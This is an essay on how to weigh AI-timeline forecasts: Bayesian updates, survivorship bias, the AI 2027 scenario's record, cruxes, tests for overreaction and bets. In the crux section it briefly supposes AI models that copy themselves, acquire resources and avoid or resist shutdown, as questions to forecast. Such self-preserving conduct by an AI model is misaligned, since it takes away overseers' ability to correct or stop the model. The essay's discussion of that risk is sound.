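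Forecasters with a good general record, human or AI, may still be inaccurate about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes research on about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI progress is one of these exceptions. He says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some of the experts he consulted deny there is any special problem to explain.

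Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, though the experts he spoke to thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. This weakness matters because many timelines, including our forecaster's, are conditional. A system that predicts election results well may be much worse at predicting what would follow from a particular result.

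AI systems could provide evidence that human forecasters can't, because people can't forget what has already happened. A developer can give a system only the information available on some past date and ask it about events that have happened since, as many times as she likes. If this worked over ten years, she could give systems only information from 2016 and find out whether those that forecast 2017 best also forecast 2026 best.

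It is hard to ensure that a system tested on past questions doesn't know what happened later. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes several such tests in which later information may have leaked in. In one, the researchers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results they gave the model, and even a few leaks could reveal answers. A ten-year test would also need a model trained on nothing written after 2016. Such a model would be far less capable than the ones people consult now, so its record might be weak evidence of how accurate they are.

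Until someone solves this problem, our forecaster should treat an AI system's timeline as one more opinion from a good short-range forecaster. Asking several systems may add little, since many run on the same few language models and draw on the same published forecasts.

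## What it shows to have been right against the majority

Suppose the system arrives in autumn 2028. Our forecaster gave that a 60% chance and her colleagues gave it 10%, so the arrival was six times as likely on her reading of the evidence as on theirs. If an observer initially gave her reading a 10% chance of being correct, the odds were one to nine. Multiplying by six gives odds of six to nine, or a 40% chance. The observer should still think that her colleagues probably read the evidence correctly and that something improbable happened.

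If the deadline passes without the system, that outcome had a probability of 0.4 on her view and 0.9 on theirs, so it was about 0.44 times as likely on hers. The probability that her view is right then falls from 10% to just under 5%.

A bolder forecast wouldn't have helped her much more. If she had said 99%, the arrival would have favoured her by 9.9 to one, and the observer would have reached 52%. Her colleagues gave the event 10%, so nobody can beat them on it by more than a factor of ten. Outliers gain most when the majority was nearly certain. If her colleagues had said 1%, the arrival would have favoured her 60% forecast by 60 to one, and the observer would have ended at 87%.

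### Quiet years

Each year that ends without the event is weak evidence against a short timeline. Suppose one forecaster has a median of three years, another has a median of twenty, and each thinks the chance is the same every year. The yearly chance is then about 21% on the short timeline and 3.4% on the long one. A year without the event is 0.82 times as likely on the short timeline as on the long one, and three such years are 0.55 times as likely. An observer who initially thought the two timelines equally likely would give the short one 45% after one year without the event and 36% after three. It would take about fifteen such years to reach odds of 20 to one against the short timeline. If the event happened in the first year, the odds would be six to one in favour of the short timeline.

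So critics who mock a short timeline after one uneventful year are claiming far too much. If the yearly chance is constant, each uneventful year moves the median date exactly one year later, so a forecaster can honestly say "three years away" every January. The critics have a better case after ten uneventful years, when the observer who started undecided should give the short timeline only a 12% chance of being right.

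This calculation assumes that the only news is that the event didn't happen, but forecasters usually learn more from what did happen. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a forecaster who had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible. When it didn't come, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, because METR's measurements had followed a fairly fast trend, but he thought the evidence against short timelines outweighed it. In 2026 the news mostly supported shorter timelines.

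### Choosing the winners afterwards

People often notice an outlier only after she has been right, which makes her success look more impressive than it is. If 200 people guess at random about five events with even odds, about six will get all five right. Suppose instead that ten of the 200 are skilled and get each event right 80% of the time. About three of those ten will have perfect records, and so will about six of the 190 guessers. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that someone is skilled from 5% to 36%. If an observer had picked out one forecaster beforehand, for reasons good enough to give her an even chance of being skilled, the same perfect record would raise that chance to 91%.

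Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting, then compared it with results from two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of professional economic forecasters.

In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) describes a survey in which one analyst correctly called six unusual outcomes for interest rates and inflation, more than anyone else. That analyst had the worst record overall, missing by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest of anyone in the last period after predicting high inflation when the consensus was low. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods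 before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Denrell's explanation is that the traits that lead people away from the consensus, such as an unusual worldview or a taste for risk, produce misses as well as hits. For example, suppose 90 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones say each quarter whether an unusual event is about to happen, and it happens one quarter in ten. The careful ones predict it 10% of the time when it is coming and 1% when it isn't. The reckless ones predict it 40% of the time either way.

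After one unusual quarter, about nine careful forecasters and four reckless ones will have predicted it. After two, the expected number who predicted both is 0.9 among the careful and 1.6 among the reckless, so someone who got both right is probably reckless. Yet a careful forecaster's alarms come true 53% of the time, and a reckless forecaster's only 10%. An observer could tell them apart by counting false alarms. Over eighteen ordinary quarters, a reckless forecaster will raise about seven, while most careful forecasters will raise none.

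Denrell's conclusion that bold successes don't indicate competence is compatible with the factor of six. The factor is the same for a reckless forecaster, but it multiplies smaller starting odds. If our forecaster has raised so many alarms that the observer gave her reading only a 2% chance of being right, the system's arrival raises that to 11%.

The survey evidence has weaknesses. A critic on the site Daily Speculations points out that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that "extreme" meant more than 20% away from the average prediction. The correlation between forecasters' success on extreme outcomes and their average error was 0.53, which would account for about 28% of the variation in error. The critic suspects a statistical artefact, because people who often stray far from the average will tend to have large errors anyway. This is a fair complaint about the measure, but Denrell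 describes a similar mechanism.

The result may not carry over fully to AI either. Denrell says that success is better evidence where skill matters more than luck, as in a sprint. Top forecasters have also underestimated AI progress for several years running, so someone who kept predicting faster progress than they did wasn't just raising alarms at random.

Scoring people only when something dramatic happens can make even a perfect forecaster look bad. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a predictable part and some noise. The perfect forecaster always gave the predictable part as the forecast, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to it. On average, the perfect forecaster missed by 0.64 standard deviations and the extremist by 2.51. But on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist did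 better, missing by 1.16 while the perfect forecaster missed by 1.35.

Lerch and his co-authors think the public judges forecasters roughly this way after a financial crash or an earthquake. Their analysis suggests grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For AI, that means looking at every time someone predicted a sudden advance, including the times when none came.

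### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is easier to judge than most, because he has published detailed scenarios twice. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right and then lists exceptions. Two of them were events that happened about two years earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI first beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025. Another was a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't materialize.

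Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, co-authored *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Readers also mostly know about the 2021 post because it turned out well. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a better test because Kokotajlo was already known for the earlier scenario and nobody could yet know how this one would turn out. It also had purposes besides forecasting. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario reaches a wide audience and gives people who disagree something concrete to start from.

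The blogger titotal examined the timelines model behind the scenario, including its code, and found very little empirical support for it. Many of its runs used a curve that rises faster than an exponential, a choice titotal considered arbitrary. Because so many parameters were set by hand, quite different curves could fit the same few data points and give quite different dates. The group had also publicised a graph that misrepresented the model's usual output.

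Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted several mistakes, including the graph, and paid titotal $500. They agreed that their curve was fairly arbitrary but thought that every AI timeline depends on some intuitive estimates. They also thought that publishing a flawed model lets others improve on it. They stood by their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their updated models gave this a 25–40% chance, with medians of 2029 and 2030.

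Those percentages limit how much the outcome can show. Suppose a critic had put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 5%. If they arrive by then, the outcome will favour the models by between five and eight to one. If they don't, it will favour the critic by only about 1.3 to 1.6 to one. People who know only the title will probably expect their failure to arrive by then to count for much more.

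The group's predicted dates initially moved later. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 by November. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat and made the change harder to follow. The group wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that four of them mistook the forecast on its website, which used Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's.

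The group deserves credit for moving towards the evidence, because outliers often don't. Beshears and Milkman studied stock analysts whose forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings were far from the consensus and turned out wrong. These analysts adjusted their full-year forecasts less in the direction of the surprise than analysts who had stayed close to the consensus, and this usually made their forecasts less accurate.

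The group has also graded the scenario repeatedly. Its first overall figure was 65% of the predicted pace, but the components varied widely. A writer at Second Thoughts noted that the figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI company revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but AI's contribution to the speed of research was at only 17%. A co-author of the scenario replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. On research speed, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because it was made before METR published its study of how AI tools affected programmers.

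In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The scenario had been right that early 2026 would be about automating coding, and roughly right about how far Chinese models lagged. But China hadn't merged its AI projects, and leading AI companies were less secure than the scenario had predicted. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, though the group suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

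*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also explains that the graders had dropped some older predictions, and that the overall pace depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers in mid-2027, but at 60%, not until early 2028. An outside grader with a fixed list of predictions would be more convincing.

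The authors' own medians for that milestone were further apart. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% interval that ran to 2070. Kokotajlo estimated the date in three ways, from METR's task lengths, from revenue and from how much AI speeds up coding, and was somewhat encouraged that the three answers nearly matched. But he had guessed the parameters for all three himself, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such guesses.

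Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied a speedup that was very unlikely under his model, and the group moved its dates much earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's prediction for research speed, once among its worst, now looked too low, though the evidence for this came largely from one heavily redacted report.

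They checked the new date with several simple methods. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, but one, which extrapolated staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from Anthropic.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the updates go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

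The group pushed its forecast later in 2025 and brought it earlier in 2026, so it doesn't seem to have been defending a fixed date. But the swings were large enough to suggest that none of its published medians deserved much confidence. Kokotajlo has so far been right that AI would advance quickly and, at least on METR's estimate, that it would start to speed up its own development. He hasn't yet been shown to be right about the date, because the scenario's central events are due in 2027.

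### The predictions that failed

Anyone who counts successful outliers also has to count the people who were just as bold and wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years.

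Some people in the industry have been similarly overconfident about much shorter periods. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with a verdict on each, includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It rates the claim mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Victor Taelin was willing to bet heavily that the small software company he runs would have AGI by the end of that year, but it did not. By AGI, he meant an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he can.

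Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance, but also gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. It called for a more precise definition and some intermediate predictions. If we treat Anthropic's prediction as a 60% forecast, its success would favour that forecast over the 6% one by ten to one, and its failure would favour the 6% forecast by 2.35 to one.

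Until an event happens, every prediction whose deadline has passed must have failed. If very capable AI arrives in 2028, the record up to 2027 will look just as bad as if it arrives in 2100, so we can't conclude from sixty years of failures that the next short timeline will fail too.

The failures are better evidence against particular ways of forecasting. Suppose a method had given very capable AI a 60% chance of arriving in each of the six decades from the 1960s to the 2010s. If those were good estimates, the chance of six misses in a row would be only 0.4%, so nobody should trust the method's 60% for the next decade. Forecasters today can say that they use measured trends, which Simon didn't have. That is a good reply as long as they derived their dates from the trends rather than choosing the dates first.

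The same count should include predictions of dates that turned out to be too late, such as the AI researchers' date for solving a major open problem in mathematics. These predictions rarely embarrass anyone, because few people remember them by the time the events happen.

### The trend, the date and the reasons

One forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* marked "false" was closer to right than that verdict suggests. Aidan McLaughlin, who posts as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but in September 2026 OpenAI claimed that a later model had solved one. If the proof holds up, McLaughlin was wrong about the date and the model but judged the trend better than the top forecasters, who that summer still thought such a result very unlikely.

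Being right about a trend provides some evidence about dates. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. When gains are fast, the people with shorter timelines deserve some credit, though less than they may claim, since people with long timelines can expect fast gains too.

Someone can also get the date right for bad reasons. Denrell thinks that anyone who had predicted at the start that the Beatles would become the most successful artists would have been right without good grounds.

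Something similar could happen to *AI 2027*. Its authors came to think that forecasting from METR's task lengths alone had huge weaknesses, and in August they added other methods and gave most weight to the speedup in coding. The arrival of a superhuman researcher in 2027 won't show that titotal was wrong about the original model. It would be better evidence for the scenario's broader idea, that AI would accelerate AI research, but only if that was how the researcher came about.

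The same distinction matters for our forecaster. Suppose her 60% consists of a 55% chance that automated research produces the system by the end of 2028 and a 5% chance that it arrives some other way, while her colleagues' 10% consists of 4% and 6%. If automated research produces the system, the evidence favours her reading by nearly 14 to one, and the observer who gave it a 10% chance of being right should now give it 60%. If the system comes from a new idea that human researchers had without much help from AI, the evidence slightly favours her colleagues, and the observer should lower the 10% to 8.5%, even though she gave the event six times the chance that they did. She can claim the larger credit only if she wrote down beforehand how she expected the system to arrive, because afterwards she could make almost any history fit.

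## Checks a forecaster can make before the event

Our forecaster can look for faults in her 60% forecast long before the end of 2028. She can search for questions that would change her mind or a colleague's, study how she has revised her forecast, predict what other people will say, and make other forecasts that resolve sooner. These checks can expose misunderstanding, overreaction or bluffing, but she could pass all of them and still be wrong about the date.

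### Finding cruxes with an opponent

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the dispute. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents look for cruxes together, and each side has to describe the other's position fairly.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of catastrophe and the median concerned participant gave 25%.

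Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The project produced about 250 ideas. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

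By the end, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarize the other's best arguments well. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

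One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. But sceptics thought it so unlikely that they didn't expect to learn much from the question. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

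Several popular topics were less useful. The median member of each group would not change their forecast on learning whether the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

Our forecaster can use arithmetic to see what makes a crux useful. Suppose she and a colleague ask whether an AI system will complete a several-week software project on its own by the end of 2027. The table shows how their forecasts for the end of 2028 might depend on the answer, and compares this with a question about a benchmark score.

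| Question | Forecaster | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Forecast now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | Ours | 70% | 80% | 13% | 60% |
| Software project | Colleague | 10% | 64% | 4% | 10% |
| Benchmark score | Ours | 80% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Benchmark score | Colleague | 80% | 11% | 6% | 10% |

The software project would shrink their 50-point gap to 16 points if the answer is yes and about 9 if it is no. The benchmark would leave a gap of 51 points after a yes and 46 after a no, which averages exactly 50 given the 80% chance of a yes. If two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer together on average, measured in percentage points. A good crux has to be something they already disagree about that will resolve sooner.

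The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggests that people who disagree a lot probably won't find any single question that helps much, because if one existed they would already disagree less. The software project in the table does provide such a question, but only because our forecaster and her colleague disagree about the project even more than about the end of 2028.

The participants' best cruxes were about whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers said they had halved their estimate of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics would learn most from the superforecasters becoming much more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would assume their peers had seen important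 new evidence. That assumption is reasonable, but our forecaster should worry if only people who already share her timeline could change her mind.

The project may understate how useful cruxes are. Participants didn't say how they would respond if several surprising things happened together, and they may have pictured different events when answering the same question. When asked whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial case that technically counts. The project's main question was also about catastrophe, and the two sides agreed on more than their answers to it suggest. Both gave around a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force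 shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have also produced few outright conversions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars who took part in 13 completed projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures probably overstate how often beliefs change, because the study left out collaborations that broke down.

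If none of her colleagues has time for this, the forecaster can look for cruxes in what they have published. *Why They Disagree* (2025) did something similar with arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast. Like the institute's project, it traced the disagreement mostly to different forecasts and causal beliefs rather than moral values. But when she works from published material, her opponent isn't there to correct her if she misdescribes his view.

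### Examining one's own revisions

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she is at 60% and expects to be at 70% next month on average, she already thinks the evidence supports 70% and should move to 70% now. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently believe that he has more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

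She can look for predictable drift in her old forecasts. If she has raised her probability after each of the last eight model releases, she should ask why she doesn't expect to raise it after the ninth. But a run in one direction isn't always a fault. On the timeline described earlier, she gives a 27% chance that the system will arrive within a year. If a year passes without it and she learns nothing else, her 60% should fall to 45%. That fall is likely, but there is a 27% chance that the system arrives and her probability rises to 100%, so the average is still 60%. If she is still at 60% after a year without the system, she should be able to name the evidence that kept her there.

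Her revisions can also be too large even if they don't drift. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that someone who updates by Bayes' rule rarely changes her mind a lot without becoming more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty.

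The proof takes two lines. Suppose her probability is p now and will be q after the next piece of news, so that the average of q is p. Writing E for an average over the possible news, the expected movement is

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²,

and the expected reduction in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p².

If she follows a question until she knows the answer, no uncertainty remains, so her total movement should average p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0%, for a total movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.3125. The two totals are equally likely and average 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

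Now suppose that someone's forecasts for the end of 2028 over the past year were 30%, 50%, 30%, 50% and 40%.

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The total movement is 0.13, but uncertainty has risen by 0.03. Other paths have to balance this one by reducing uncertainty by more than their movement. For example, someone who goes straight from 30% to 0% has a movement of only 0.09 and reduces her uncertainty by 0.21. If the forecaster's estimates on other questions also go back and forth, she is probably overreacting to news.

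A single forecast that swings between 30% and 50% proves little, because the news may have gone back and forth too. Augenblick and Rabin measure a forecast's total movement as the sum of its squared changes. For a forecast that starts at 50%, they prove that a Bayesian has less than a 5% chance of a total above 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Each swing between 30% and 50% adds only 0.04, so it would take about 33 swings to reach even 1.31.

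The test becomes useful when a forecaster applies it to many questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the standard version only on data with a total movement of at least 3. Forecasts that start at 30% average 0.21 of movement each by the time they resolve, so about fifteen would be enough. She can also run the test before the questions resolve by comparing the movement so far with the reduction in uncertainty so far.

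Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to do the same on others, so the test seems to detect a lasting habit.

A normal result doesn't show that she is updating well, because opposite mistakes can cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that the system will arrive in time, then sees a benchmark score that is 1.2 times as likely if it will as if it won't. She should move to 64%, but she might treat the score as twice as likely and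 move to 75%. If she instead saw a result that was ten times as likely, she should move to 94% but might stop at 86%. Most AI news is weak evidence, so she has many opportunities to overreact.

The test is also much better at detecting people who change their minds too often than people who never do. Someone who has said 60% every month for three years has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so she passes. She could then conclude that she is open-minded even if she is dogmatic.

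The test for overreaction doesn't work on median dates either. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, but nobody can tell from the dates alone whether he overreacted. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be common for a rational person if the quantity being forecast can vary enough. A critic would also need to know how wide Lifland's distribution was each time. His revisions would be easier to check if he published a probability for one fixed deadline at every update.

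### Predicting other people's answers

Researchers can use reciprocal scoring to reward forecasters on questions that won't resolve for decades. They divide people into two groups and pay each person according to how close she comes to the other group's median forecast. If she thinks the other group has the same evidence and is also trying to be accurate, her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about their median, so she has a reason to think hard about the question.

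A forecaster who knows she is an outlier has a different incentive. If she knows that the other group will say 10%, she gets the best score by writing down 10%, whatever she believes. Reciprocal scoring can therefore test whether she understands the majority, but not whether the majority is right.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, can select an answer that most people rejected. Researchers ask people to give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted.

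In their best-known example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people say yes and 35 say no. Those who say yes have no reason to expect much disagreement, and predict that 80% will say yes. Those who say no realize that others will make the obvious mistake, and predict that 71% will say yes. On average, the 100 people predict that 77% will say yes and 23% will say no. Since 35% actually say no, the correct answer is more popular than predicted, or "surprisingly popular".

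This works because nobody is sure which answer is correct. Suppose everyone understands that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 65% would if it weren't. They predict a yes share between the two. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share is 65%, which is lower than they predicted. The correct answer, "no", gets more votes than expected because people's predictions allow for the possibility that it is wrong.

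In a group of ten, the "surprisingly popular" answer can depend on one person's guess about what the others will say, which isn't evidence about AI. Suppose our forecaster and her nine colleagues each say whether the system is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2028. She says yes and they all say no, so 10% of the group says yes. If her colleagues each predicted that 5% of the group would say yes and she predicted 20%, the average prediction is 6.5%, and "yes" is surprisingly popular. If she had instead predicted 60%, the average would be 10.5%, and "no" would win.

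The main problem with the method is that it needs people to agree on how opinions would look if each answer were true, and a larger survey wouldn't solve this. Everyone can imagine why people might mistake Philadelphia for the capital of Pennsylvania, but AI forecasters mostly know their own circle. If 10% of an industry expects AGI within two years and everyone else has met only a few such people, they might guess that the share is 3%. Short timelines would then be surprisingly popular simply because the people who hold them socialize with one another. The method could favor the false belief of any small, little-known group for the same reason.

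Published surveys cause another problem. Once people have read that 10% of researchers expect AGI within two years, they will predict 10%, and neither answer will be more popular than predicted. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania, so at best the method would find the answer that people's combined evidence supports, and that answer could still be wrong.

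In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. If understanding other people is a sign of good judgement in general, it is a reason to trust the lower estimates.

The finding may also reflect who took part. Suppose seven out of ten people put a risk at 1% and three put it at 20%, so the median is 1%. If everyone assumes that others think somewhat as they do, the seven might guess a median of 2% and the three might guess 10%. The seven predict the group better, but only because they are in the majority. The finding also concerns the size of the risks, not the date of AGI.

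Before asking her colleagues for their numbers, a forecaster can write down what she thinks each will say and why. If she expected 30% and they say 10%, she has misjudged either how they read the evidence or how much weight they give it, and she should find out which. If she correctly predicted 10%, their answer gives her little new information, but she should check that her all-things-considered view already accounted for their disagreement.

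### Recorded predictions and bets

Our forecaster can also turn the cruxes she finds into dated predictions. She gave a 70% chance to an AI system completing the long software project by the end of 2027, and her colleague gave it 10%. If it happens, she will have given the outcome seven times the probability her colleague did. An observer who had given her reading of the evidence a 10% chance of being right should then raise that to 44%, a year before the main deadline. If it doesn't happen, her colleague will have given the outcome three times the probability she did, and the observer should drop to under 4%. If they had given 70% and 60%, she would need far more questions to learn as much.

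She has to publish these predictions before she knows which will succeed, and leave the failed ones visible. She also has to describe each outcome in enough detail that somebody who dislikes her could judge whether it happened. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of AI predictions with stated probabilities, gives a 40% chance to a system that can tell from video whether a chess player has broken the touch-move rule, under which players must move a piece they touch. The system has to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases, and people must have had plenty of opportunity to search for games it misjudges. Somebody still has to decide which cases are ambiguous and which justifications are reasonable.

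A bet adds a penalty for exaggeration. Suppose the forecaster pays a colleague $35 for a promise of $100 if the system arrives by the end of 2028. She expects a profit of $25 because she puts the probability at 60%, and he expects the same profit because he puts it at 10%. If she refuses the bet, she may not believe her 60% as firmly as she says, or it may be only her independent impression. If she would pay at most $15, that suggests her all-things-considered view is about 15%.

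A forecaster's willingness to bet is evidence that she is sincere, but much weaker evidence that she is right. Victor Taelin offered to bet heavily that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he was wrong.

A transformative event may also change what the winnings from a bet on it are worth. If very capable AI makes most goods cheap, or destroys the institutions that enforce debts, our forecaster may have little use for $100 after it arrives. Suppose she thinks $100 would then be worth only a fifth as much to her as it is today. She would pay at most $12 for the promise of $100, even though she still gives the event a 60% chance, and someone who saw only the price might conclude that she nearly agreed with her colleagues. If she instead expected to lose her job and need the money more, so that each dollar was worth 1.5 times as much to her as it is today, she would pay up to $90.

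She can avoid some of this by taking the money first. Her colleague gives her $100 now, which she can spend while it is still worth something, and she repays a larger sum at the end of 2028 only if the system hasn't arrived. She puts the chance of arrival at 60%, so she thinks she has a 40% chance of having to repay and expects to gain if the sum is below $250. He puts the chance of arrival at 10%, so he expects to gain if the sum is above $111. Ignoring interest, they should both accept any sum between those figures.

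He then has to trust her to pay. If he sees a one-in-five chance that she will have spent the money or will refuse, he needs at least $139. They also need to name a judge to decide whether a system that can do nearly every desk job counts, and to agree on what happens if governments halt AI development. The judge may find it harder to stay neutral if the stakes are large.

Bets on the intermediate questions are easier to settle. If our forecaster wins a bet with her colleague on the software project, he can pay her at the end of 2027, when money will probably still buy much the same things. Winning wouldn't prove her right about 2028, since he could accept that he underestimated AI's ability to write software and still doubt that it will soon do every desk job. Before they bet, she can ask him to write down how far he would raise his 10% if he lost. He said 64% in the table, and if he now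 gives a much lower number, they haven't found a crux.
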